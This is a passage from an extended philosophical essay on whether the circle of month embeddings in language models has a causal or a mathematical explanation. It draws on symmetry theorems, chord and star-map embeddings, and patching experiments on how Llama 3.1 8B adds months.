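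A defender of the mathematical reading can make a smaller assumption. Instead of taking for granted that training ends at the leading modes, we can take for granted only the training algorithm, and ask why this algorithm produces a circle when we run it on this text. An algorithm is a set of written instructions, so it seems as much a part of the question as the bridges are. Whether this works depends on how we know that the vectors are the leading modes:

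| Embeddings | Why they consist of the leading modes | What the theorem leaves to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Computed directly from counts in Wikipedia | By definition, since the researchers calculated the modes and used them as coordinates | Why the text has these statistics |
| Trained with the simplified version of word2vec | A proof about the algorithm, with some steps still conjectural | Why the text has these statistics |
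| Gemma 2 2B | No proof; its vectors resemble the predicted curve | Why the text has these statistics, and how training produced such vectors |

The first row supports the mathematical reading best. If the researchers had used something other than the modes, they would have computed different embeddings, and a question about these embeddings would no longer apply. The second row supports it nearly as well because of the proof about training. The third row supports it less well because no theorem derives the circle from Gemma's training algorithm alone.

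There is reason for caution even in the second row. When a computer runs without faults, everything a program produces follows mathematically from its code, its input and its random numbers. This includes the circle, but also the odd position of "May" when Gemma receives the word alone, and every mistake the model makes. If following necessarily from the code were enough, each of these would have a distinctively mathematical explanation. Jha and colleagues objected that adding conditions to the question makes the category worthless, and for software this seems right.

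The proof about the circle is distinctive because it uses so few facts about the training run. It leaves out the starting weights (as long as they are small), the order of the text and almost everything in the text apart from pairwise counts. A full record of the arithmetic would show that the circle had to appear in one run, but it couldn't be used to show the same for another run.

### From the circle back to the text

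The reversal test is a bigger problem for the mathematical reading. Suppose a model's vectors put the months at equal steps around every circle, and their dot products reproduce the co-occurrence matrix. The dot products then depend only on the distance between months, so the matrix must be cyclic. This argument is as valid as the original and uses much the same mathematics, but nobody would say that people write about the months in a cyclic way because a model stores them on circles.

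Storan and colleagues reason in this direction for a good purpose. They wanted to know whether the statistics of text could explain other researchers' finding that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. They had no co-occurrence matrix for the text that Mistral Large 2 learned from, so they used the dot products between the model's own vectors for 188 objects instead. These dot products depended roughly on how far apart the objects are in the sky, with averages over 10-degree bands accounting for 49 per cent of the variation. The strongest modes were close to the waves that the theory predicts for a sphere.

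The inference from the model to its text may be correct, but the check can't show that the text shaped the model, because it uses the model's own dot products to stand for the text. For independent evidence, the researchers looked at 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence already tracked positions in the sky. The embeddings from these books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled labels. This supports the claim that some text has the right statistics, though the researchers had selected the books for nearly that property.

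What, then, gives the explanation its direction? The simplest answer is time. Google collected the text before it trained the model, and editing the model's vectors afterwards changes nothing that anybody wrote. Buijsman gives a version of this answer for software in general. The data must exist before the optimisation can use them, and the optimisation must finish before the model can process an input, so the order of execution supplies the asymmetry that the equations lack. (A model's output can end up in the training text of a later model. That makes a chain of models and texts, and each link still runs forwards.)

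Some philosophers prefer an account of the direction of explanation that doesn't rely on time. On one proposal, the explanans fixes the explanandum but not the reverse. The deletion experiment seems to support this for the months, since the circle survived a change to the matrix and so doesn't fix the matrix. But Buijsman points out that such an asymmetry can disappear when we add detail. Some tools find the smallest change to an input that would give a chosen output, and one could likewise look for the smallest edit to Wikipedia that would put the months on a line.

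*The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* suggests another way, which is to describe the explanandum more narrowly and then ask what would happen if the mathematics were different. If, impossibly, one could untie a trefoil knot without cutting it, Terry would have untied his shoelace. But this gives no reason to think that a loop he did untie would have contained a trefoil. The same test works for the months. If cyclic matrices had modes of some other shape, models trained on the same text would arrange the months differently, but people would still write about December as they do now. Reasoning about impossible mathematics is strange, but the asymmetry seems real, and it doesn't depend on which came first.

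### The argument for a causal explanation

The opposite argument starts from experiments:

1. Changing the text changes the arrangement of the months.
2. If changing one thing, and nothing else, changes another, the first is a cause of the second.
3. The symmetry explanation works by describing this cause.
4. So the symmetry explanation is causal.

The first premise is the strongest. In the extreme case it needs no experiment, because a model trained on text without month names would have no circle of months. Two results support it for less drastic changes. In the small matrix, the months lost their order when number words were the only words left that could help order them. The arithmetic models learned different periods when the researchers changed the number base. Nobody has yet trained a language model on text with altered months, so the evidence for this exact case comes from calculation.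 A different result from that experiment would be very surprising, because a model learns about the months only from its text.

The second premise is the interventionist account. Lange accepts that the number of strawberries passes its test but denies that the explanation of the mother's failure is causal, so the dispute is over the third premise.

That premise is true of only some steps. To explain why the text has a falling kernel, or why Gemma's vectors reflect it, we have to describe what writers did and what training did. But the step from the leading modes to the circle works the same way however the vectors came to be the leading modes, even when Karkada and colleagues compute the vectors without any training, so it doesn't matter in that step that the text is a cause.

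So the explanation of the circle in Gemma is causal, with a mathematical step in the middle. This conclusion is fairly firm. A complete proof that training a transformer always yields the leading modes would enlarge the mathematical part and put Gemma in the same position as the word embeddings, but the statistics of the text would still need a causal explanation.

### Why different models agree

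The causal reading is weakest at explaining why the same circle appears across models. If the months were arranged around a ring at random, the probability of calendar order would be 1 in 19,958,400, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Chance can't explain one such circle, let alone one in every model that researchers have examined. We couldn't tell from separate causal histories of the models whether they share the circle for the same reason.

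But a defender of the causal reading can give one explanation for all these models instead of a separate history for each. Causal explanations can leave out detail, and the models all learned from text written by people who use the same calendar. This is a common cause, like the one contaminated well that explains why a whole street fell ill.

The common cause is part of the answer, but it doesn't determine how a model responds to the text. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text, and only the transformer had readable remainders. But the months form a circle in systems that work very differently, including a transformer, a small compression network and a direct calculation with no training. To explain why such different procedures give the same result, we need to find a property they share and know that anything with this property has the circle. In each case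 the vectors consist of the leading modes, and by the theorem any such vectors have the circle.

Simon and colleagues see universal behaviour of this kind as a sign of which phenomena need a theory. They compare it with critical phenomena in physics, in which quite different materials behave alike near a phase transition. They expect the theory to be a mechanics of learning, with gradients in place of forces, and in that respect it would be causal. But a mechanics usually explains why different systems behave alike by showing that most of their differences don't matter, and the theorem does this for any procedure that keeps the leading modes.

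The arguments favour the mathematical reading for the pattern, but less firmly than they favour the causal reading for a single model. The explanation assumes that the models share the property, and for transformers the evidence for this is that their vectors resemble the predicted curve. If GPT-2 had its circle because of seasonal words and Llama had one because of a penalty on weights, the agreement between them would be a coincidence in Lange's sense, even though each circle had a good explanation. Nobody has ruled this out, but the prior work on word embeddings makes it unlikely, because two unrelated processes would have to favour the same circle out of the five that go round once to five times.

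### Can a mathematical object have causes?

Philosophers who write about neural networks have mostly discussed how to explain what a trained model does, and few discuss how its representations form. Their disagreement is still relevant to the circle, because some of them deny that models have causes in the strict sense.

Buijsman argues that a machine-learning model is an abstract object. It approximates a mathematical function, and it is a piece of software, which many philosophers regard as a specification distinct from any particular computer that runs it. The causal processes in the chips belong to the implementation, so strictly speaking, an explanation of the model itself can't be causal.

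He still keeps nearly everything that interventionists want. A model's output depends on its input, and the function it computes depends on the training data and the optimisation procedure. His example is a face-recognition system that was trained mostly on light-skinned faces and was much less accurate for people with darker skin. When the developers made the data more representative, the accuracy gap shrank considerably. Buijsman goes through Woodward's conditions for an intervention, removes the word "cause", and finds that changes to such a system's data satisfy all of them.

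If he is right, the explanation of the circle in Gemma is entirely non-causal. But his view also implies that if Gemma is an abstract function, it has its circle whether or not anybody trains it, just as 17 was prime before anyone counted. Training only determines which function ends up on Google's computers. So even on the abstract view, there is a causal explanation of why they run a function that has a circle.

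In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley also prefers non-causal explanations, but for a different reason. He argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail because the networks have too many interconnected nodes for anyone to change one surgically. This now looks too pessimistic, because Engels and colleagues replaced a single position on the months' circle and the answer changed as they expected.

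But Grimsley also raises a doubt about the mathematical alternative. In Königsberg it is obvious how the graph represents the city, but with a network we usually want to know how the mathematics connects with the world, for instance how the network distinguishes strawberries from bananas. The same problem arises for the months, because the theorem is about a matrix, and the difficult part is to show that the matrix has the right relation both to the text and to Gemma's vectors.

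Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) agree with Buijsman that networks are mathematical objects but draw a different conclusion. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they define mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithms, as the search for explanations that meet four requirements. The explanations must concern the model itself rather than a larger system built around it, refer to real entities, describe a continuous causal chain, and be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the field as an empirical science of formal objects. We know every weight of a network exactly but still have to find out by experiment how it works.

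The symmetry explanation doesn't meet this definition. It explains a feature of the model by a general feature of the data, without describing the steps in between. It also concerns how the circle formed, while a mechanistic explanation would show what the circle does when the model answers a question. This doesn't count against it, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful too. But a researcher who accepts their definition can't count the theorem as a discovery about Gemma's mechanism.

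In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the most direct reply to the claim that software has no causes, treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. A program has variables that depend on one another according to fixed rules, and we can intervene on it by setting a variable to a chosen value and running the rest. Programmers do this when they debug. On this view, a system such as a network implements an algorithm only if setting a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the system. A high-level description that passes this test is a causal abstraction of the system.

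On this approach, we can call the text a cause of the circle even if we think of training as an abstract algorithm, because the text is an input to the algorithm and we can ask what would happen if we changed it. Geiger and colleagues and Buijsman would describe the same experiment in almost the same way, but they disagree about whether the word "cause" applies.

However, the match under intervention has to be a reasonable one. Geiger and colleagues discuss a result by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that if we allow arbitrarily complicated translations between network and algorithm, then under mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm. Geiger and colleagues don't fully resolve this problem, but they argue that the way a network generalises should help to decide which translations count. The problem is less serious for the months' circle, because one only has to subtract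 an average and rotate the space to see it, and rotation is among the simplest translations that researchers use.

### Explaining by shape

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) defends a different kind of non-causal explanation. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a curve is closed. Rabiza uses the philosopher Daniel Kostić's schema, in which a topological property explains an empirical one if the empirical property would have been different had the topological one been different, and if citing the topological property answers the question we asked.

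His clearest example is a small network with one hidden unit that has to separate points near the middle of a line from points near both ends. A single unit of the usual smooth kind keeps the points in order, so wherever the network cuts the line, some of the end points remain on the same side as the middle ones. No amount of training can fix this, but the task becomes possible with two hidden units.

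This is a better example of a mathematical explanation than the circle in Gemma, because the question already specifies the network. If we ask why a network with one hidden unit fails, adding a second unit changes the question. We also don't need anything like condition (c), because the failure doesn't depend on where training ends.

Another of Rabiza's cases is closer to that of the months. Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the first-layer filters of many image networks form a loop, in which neighbouring filters detect edges at slightly different angles. When they fixed a network's filters in an ideal loop and trained the rest of the network on handwritten digits, it recognised photographs of house numbers much better than a network with random filters did. Rabiza uses the loop to explain this performance, whereas we want to explain why the months form a loop.

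We can still fill in the schema for the months. Their statistics form a closed cycle, and if they had been open-ended, like those of historical years, the model would have arranged the months in an open curve. This correctly explains why the curve closes. But a topological property can't distinguish a circle from a long, thin loop or explain the steps of 30 degrees, so we need Fourier analysis for both. Also, twelve separate points don't strictly form a closed curve until we decide which ones to join, and the weekday experiments suggest that the points may really be separate.

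Rabiza concludes that many topological accounts of networks are only candidate explanations, because their evidence consists of correlations. He also accepts that some explanations combine causes and topology.

### Choosing a position

A careful reader might take any of four positions on the explanation as a whole. The first is that it is causal throughout, and that the theorem is a calculating tool, like the integral in the explanation of the charged wire. This is plausible for Gemma but harder to maintain for the pattern across models. We use the integral to calculate one field from one force law, whereas the theorem applies to procedures that have almost no steps in common.

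One could also hold that a single counterfactual account covers the whole explanation, since each part tells us what would have been different if something else had been. Buijsman's view comes close to this, as does the idea, which *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* examines, that Woodward's theory could grow into a general theory of explanation. A single account has the advantage of treating the text, the kernel and the number of dimensions in the same way. Its disadvantage is that it groups together two different kinds of change, since we can edit a corpus but can consider a change in the theorem only by reasoning about impossible mathematics. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* says that we value causal explanation because it helps us to control things, and by that standard the distinction is worth keeping.

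A third reader might say that it doesn't matter whether we call the explanation causal or mathematical once we have listed what depends on what. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for something similar in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they recommend choosing between descriptions of a network according to what we want to do with them. Much of Buijsman's dispute with Geiger and colleagues seems to be verbal, so this view has some merit.

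The remaining position, that the narrow questions have mathematical answers and the rest have causal ones, fits the four questions best. We would also expect it from Lange's treatment of the cicadas and Andersen's view that causal and mathematical explanations complement each other. Lange has no reason to resist it because, as the review of *Because Without Cause* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses, he has never questioned the importance of causal explanation in science.

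The label does matter for condition (c). If we call the whole explanation mathematical, we are likely to treat (c) as settled, as though training had to yield the leading modes in any model. For transformers this is a hypothesis, and it has less evidence than any other part of the explanation.

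## What does each reading allow us to predict about other models, data and behaviour?

The hypothesis that transformers build their vectors from the leading modes matters most for predicting cases nobody has examined yet, such as a new model, another family of words, or a model's answers to questions about dates. The explanation of the circle in a single model is causal with a mathematical step in the middle, and the causal and mathematical parts support different kinds of prediction.

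### Predicting from a theorem and predicting from experiments

The mathematical part lets us predict that any system meeting the four conditions for a visible circle will have one. This applies to transformers, recurrent networks, untrained tables of counts and designs not yet invented, and no experiment could make it more certain.

We can't tell from the theorem alone which systems meet its conditions, though. Chinese, for example, numbers its months, so January is "one-month" and November is "ten-one-month". If a model splits these names into characters, its vectors for January and November may resemble each other because both names end in the same two characters, much as Gemma 2 2B's vectors for 1735 and 1835 resemble each other. The theorem would still be true, but we would have to examine the model to learn whether it applies.

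No proof shows that training a transformer satisfies condition (c), so we can check the condition only by comparing a model's vectors with the predicted ones. For the months, that comparison already shows whether the vectors form a circle, so the theorem predicts nothing new. It can make new predictions if we also assume that a model which builds its month vectors from the leading modes does the same for other families of words. That assumption is about how training works, and it could be false.

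The causal part supports predictions within the range where researchers have tested the dependence. Woodward's account doesn't require a causal relation to hold everywhere. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, but only until the weight permanently deforms the metal. For the link between text and geometry, the tested range includes word embeddings from Wikipedia and small transformers that learned addition in different number bases. We can reasonably expect the same link in a new transformer trained on similar English text. We have less reason to expect it in a very different network, since an LSTM trained on the same text as a transformer did not end up with readable remainders.

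Suppose a new model has no circle of months. The theorem remains true, and we learn that the model fails one of its conditions, though not which one. The causal generalisation was wrong about this model, so we have to narrow its range. But although it can be wrong in this way, we can use it to predict what would happen if we changed the text, which we can't do with the theorem alone.

### Text that is only nearly symmetric

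No real text is exactly symmetric, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any. Researchers therefore start by replacing the co-occurrence matrix with its symmetric average. Storan and colleagues did this for the months, and the average accounted for 87 per cent of the variation. The theorem applies exactly to this average, which is the symmetric matrix closest to the real one, as measured by the sum of squared differences.

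They then have to show that the remaining 13 per cent doesn't change the modes much. The Davis–Kahan limit on the sine of the tilt of the circle's plane is the departure divided by a gap between eigenvalues. For the twelve months alone, the published eigenvalues imply a departure of at least about 1.05, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a gap of at most about 1.0. The limit is therefore above 1, and since a sine never exceeds 1, it allows any tilt. A finer measure of the departure might give a tighter limit.

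In practice the plane tilts much less than that. The two leading modes lie 99 per cent and 86 per cent within the plane of the once-round waves, compared with about 17 per cent for a random direction. These measurements, together with the match of 0.96 between predicted and actual positions, show that near symmetry is good enough for a short list of words. The proof is informative only for a large vocabulary with many seasonal words.

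Some families of words have no exact symmetry. For example, no shift of a US map moves every state to where another one was. Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence between the 48 contiguous states falls off exponentially with distance, and computed the modes of this kernel numerically. The strongest modes vary slowly across the map, as the slowest waves do around the year. They found similar patterns in word embeddings from Wikipedia, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the kernel's two parameters by eye, and for Gemma they left out the strongest mode, which distinguished states with two-word names such as New York. The comparison supports the expectation that the strongest modes vary slowly, but it doesn't test their exact shape.

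### From a cycle to any group of symmetries

Shifts around a cycle are only one kind of symmetry. Storan and colleagues proved a theorem that covers any finite group of symmetries, and versions of it for continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere.

The theorem uses representations, which assign a matrix to each symmetry so that performing two symmetries in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For the months, we can represent moving forward by one month as a 30-degree rotation of the plane. Moving forward by two months is then a 60-degree rotation, and moving forward by twelve is no rotation. A representation is irreducible if we can't split it into smaller ones.

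The theorem for finite groups applies to a set of words and a group of symmetries in which exactly one symmetry turns any given word into any other. If none of the symmetries changes the co-occurrence matrix, then, up to a rotation of the whole arrangement, every coordinate of the words' embeddings is a constant multiple of an entry from one of the group's irreducible matrices. For the months, these entries are the sines and cosines of the rotation angles, so the result about circles is a special case.

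As with the three kernels for the seasons, the symmetry determines only which shapes are possible, and which of them are large enough to see depends on the constants, which are set by the text. The theorem extends the mathematical prediction to many more kinds of data, but it still assumes condition (c).

### Chords in Bach

The first new test uses the major and minor triads in music. A triad is a chord of three notes, and there are 24 major and minor triads, two for each of the twelve notes of the scale. Transposition moves every note up by the same number of semitones. Inversion turns rising intervals into falling ones and exchanges major and minor. For example, one inversion turns C major into F minor and G major into B-flat minor. The transpositions and inversions form a group of 24 symmetries, one for each triad.

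Storan and colleagues counted how often chords occur near each other in a standard collection of 371 Bach chorales, which contains about 24,000 chords. If transposition were an exact symmetry, the matrix of counts for the 24 triads would have only 26 different values: seven for pairs of major chords, seven for pairs of minor chords and twelve for mixed pairs. Inversion symmetry would also require the minor pairs to have the same values as the major pairs, leaving 19.

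Transposition alone accounts for 83.0 per cent of the variation, and adding inversion lowers this only to 82.2 per cent. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. Other plausible symmetries did worse. One with 15 values, which treats major and minor chords as two unrelated cycles, reached 44 per cent.

The theorem then predicts pairs of circles, one for the major and one for the minor chords, with the same radius and in the same plane. If $m$ counts semitones up from C, chord $m$ sits at the angle

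$$30^\circ\times hm+\varphi\ \text{ (major)},\qquad 30^\circ\times hm-\varphi\ \text{ (minor)},$$

where $h$ is a whole number from 1 to 5. The symmetry doesn't determine the angle $\varphi$, the radius or which $h$ gives the largest circle, so the researchers calculated these from the chord counts.

In Bach, the largest circle has $h=5$, so chords one semitone apart are 150 degrees apart on it. Chords a fifth apart, or seven semitones, are $7\times150=1050$ degrees apart, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Neighbours on the circle are therefore a fifth apart, an order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions match the embeddings at a cosine of 0.98, against 0.40 with shuffled labels. In the next two planes, the cosines are 0.94 and 0.80.

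The symmetry would also have allowed a circle in semitone order. Bach's text produces the circle of fifths because his harmony moves between chords a fifth apart much more often than between chords a semitone apart. A prediction that the scale would appear in its usual order, as the months do, would therefore have been wrong.

The researchers computed the chord embeddings directly from the counts, so, as they acknowledge, the match of 0.98 follows almost automatically from the 82 per cent. They also examined ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. Its third layer has the same two interleaved circles, with a match of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. But they chose that layer because the pattern was strong there, and they calculated the radius and the angle $\varphi$ from ChordBERT's own vectors. Allison Lahnala and colleagues had earlier found the circle of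 fifths in embeddings from about 89,000 popular songs, so the circle isn't specific to Bach.

The most convincing evidence that the symmetry helps with prediction comes from held-out chorales. The researchers fitted the 19 values to some chorales and used them to predict the embeddings from others. With only twelve chorales, the predictions reached a cosine of 0.89. Predicting from the raw counts, without assuming any symmetry, took about 50 chorales to do as well. With enough data, the raw counts gave slightly better predictions, as we would expect if the symmetry is only approximate.

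### Stars and constellations

The third test concerns the sphere of stars and constellations in language models. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich discovered this sphere by asking models which objects are close to each other in the sky.

If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the modes are waves on a sphere, called spherical harmonics. They come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, from slow to fast. The slowest three are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting them gives a copy of the celestial sphere. The theorem also predicts the faster waves, which were not reported in the original discovery.

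In Mistral Large 2, the strongest modes come in roughly this order. The first four mostly match the slowest waves, and the next four match the second group. The first group has one more mode than predicted because the first mode mainly separates stars from constellations. The best-fitting three-dimensional slice of the first four modes matched the true positions at a cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The second group matched at 0.73, against 0.17 when shuffled.

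This comparison is better than the one for ChordBERT in one respect, because the positions of the stars come from astronomy and not from the model. But it can't show how the vectors got their shape, because the researchers had to use the model's own dot products in place of a co-occurrence matrix. Any set of vectors consists of the modes of its own table of dot products, so condition (c) can't fail in such a test. The sky data therefore don't test what Storan and colleagues call their "empirical premise", which amounts to assuming that training on real text gives a language model vectors like those of a word embedding.

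The prediction does not hold for every model. Of the seven models examined, five had the waves clearly in order and Mixtral 8x22B was a borderline case. In GPT-OSS-120B, the order was scrambled, and the angle between two objects accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in the dot products, compared with 49 per cent in Mistral Large 2. Someone who had seen only the other six models would have predicted the wrong result for GPT-OSS-120B. This result does not contradict the theorem, but we can't tell whether GPT-OSS-120B learned from different text or turned similar text into different vectors.

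In the 17 million words of Wikipedia that gave the researchers the circle of months, co-occurrence of star names had a correlation of only 0.01 with closeness in the sky, no better than chance. This is partly because many star names have other meanings, such as "peacock" and "mimosa". The researchers therefore turned to books to find out whether text has the right statistics. The same text can have one symmetry and lack another, so we have to check each family of words separately.

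They used the same correlation to choose four of the 24 astronomy books, and in those four it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The embeddings from these books matched the true positions at a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. All four books direct the reader around the sky from one object to the next. Together they have 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to count.

The choice of books weakens this result, because it favoured books in which the slowest waves were likely to be strong. The researchers chose books by how well co-occurrence correlated with the cosine of the angle between two objects, and the strength of the slowest waves also depends on how closely co-occurrence follows that cosine. They point out that passing this test makes a recognisable sphere much more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The shuffled figure of 0.22 comes from the four chosen books.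 A stricter comparison would shuffle the positions first and then choose the books again by the same test.

However, four of the 24 books passed the 5 per cent threshold, and we would expect about one to pass by luck, so the selection isn't arbitrary. The second group of waves is a fairer test because the researchers didn't select for it directly. It matched at 0.39, while 95 per cent of shuffled arrangements scored below 0.35, so the evidence is positive but weak. The books show that text with this symmetry exists, but not that writing about astronomy usually has it.

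The researchers suggest that the model's sphere is sharper because the model was trained on more text. In simulations based on the four books, a match as good as the model's would take 32 to 64 times as much text, or four to eight million words of similar writing. They consider this a plausible amount for such a large model. But a model could also have learned the positions from lists of coordinates in star catalogues, and deciding between these possibilities would require examining or changing its training text.

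### Adding months without the circle

All these predictions concern the shape of the vectors, not how a model reasons with them. If the months lie on a circle, turning it by 180 degrees is a natural way to find the month six months after August, but the model may use another method.

Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, as with three months after June, but was right 55 per cent of the time when the answer fell in a later year. Both would be the same kind of turn on a circle, so the difference counts against the idea that the model rotates. Accuracy also depended on the wording. For up to twelve months ahead, it was 81 per cent with the standard question but 19 per cent when the question was about a pregnant woman's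 due date.

They then used patching, which means copying part of an internal vector from one run of the model into another to see how the answer changes. To find which part to copy, they ran an optimisation procedure that searches for a few directions (eight out of 4,096 for months) that contain a particular piece of information.

Just before one step in layer 18, the starting month and the number of months to add were in separate places. In 93 per cent of cases, copying the directions for the starting month from one question into another changed the answer as if the second question had named the first question's month. After that step, copying the starting month no longer worked well, but copying the result of the calculation worked in 85 per cent of cases. The model therefore combines the two inputs in layer 18. Ordinary sums such as "6+8=" gave a similar pattern at the same layer.

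This suggested that the model uses the same method for both, and the researchers tested the idea by patching between the two tasks:

- **From sums to dates.** They copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model treats months as numbers, it should answer "February", because 14 is two more than 12. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours alike, and for months this was about as good as the model's normal performance.
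- **From dates to sums.** They copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then gave the predicted number, 14, in over 60 per cent of cases if we also count 114, which it sometimes gave instead. It never answered with a month.

The patches from dates to sums also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as those with totals of 3 and 15, which both give March. So at layer 18 the model had not yet reduced the total to a position in the year. When it got a question about months wrong, it had often added correctly, and the correct total appeared in 63 per cent of the patches from these questions. The model's difficulty was in converting the total to a month. For twenty months after October, for example, it had to turn 30 into June.

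The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Switching these off cut accuracy on months from 81 to 37 per cent and on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the same part of the layer cut accuracy only to 78 per cent on months and 86 per cent on ordinary addition. The 28 neurons work with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and not with a period of 12.

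This shows that a circular arrangement of the months doesn't tell us how the model calculates with them. The circle records which month the question named, and it may also help turn 14 into February at the end of the calculation, but Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse that step. They also studied only one model and only questions that add time, so the calculation might differ for a question such as "how many months are there between July and September?"

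Neither reading of the symmetry explanation would have predicted the result. The theorem describes where the vectors lie, and the experiments on text address why they lie there. To predict the model's answers, we also need to know which parts of the vectors the later layers use.

### A prediction about weekdays

Suppose somebody says that the next language model will put the weekdays on a circle and reason with it. The sentence contains several claims, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

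| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If the four conditions hold for the weekdays, they form a circle in calendar order | Proved, for any model |
| The weekdays lie around a ring in calendar order in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Measured |
| The next model will have the same ring | Guessed, on good grounds |
| Positions between two days mean something to the model | Tested in three models, with little support |
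| The model adds days by turning the ring | Tested in one model and found to be false |
| The next model will reason with the ring | Guessed, on weak grounds |

The proof requires the co-occurrence of weekdays to be nearly cyclic. The Wikipedia measurements above are for months, and weekdays may be less regular, because people probably mention Saturday and Sunday together more often than Tuesday and Wednesday. The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B is somewhat uneven, with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees, while perfect symmetry would make every gap about 51 degrees.

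A ring of weekdays is also weaker evidence for the symmetry account than a ring of months. Seven points can go around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and mirror images, so a random arrangement would be in calendar order one time in 360. One model could have such a ring by chance, but several are unlikely to. The guess about the next model is a good one if that model is a transformer trained on ordinary text, but the scrambled stars in GPT-OSS-120B are a reason not to treat the guess as certain.

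Gupta and colleagues provide evidence on the positions between days. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that give two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If positions on the ring were like positions on a dial, the vector should have moved to a point between the two days. Instead it kept pointing towards one of them and moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27 per cent when the sentence favoured neither day.

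Another experiment tested whether a position between two days on the ring represents a time of day. Moving a day's vector up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Rotating the vector around the ring would therefore be an ineffective way for a developer to adjust the time of day that the model predicts.

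The claim about reasoning is the hardest to extend to another model, whether we expect that model to calculate with circles or not. A network can calculate with circles, as the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 does. But Llama 3.1 8B could reuse the ordinary addition it had learned, and a larger model has probably learned ordinary addition even better. The larger model may also answer every question about weekdays correctly, in which case it wouldn't show the drop in accuracy at the end of the week that gave a clue in the smaller model. To find out how it calculates, researchers would have to repeat the patching experiments, which require access to the model's internal vectors.
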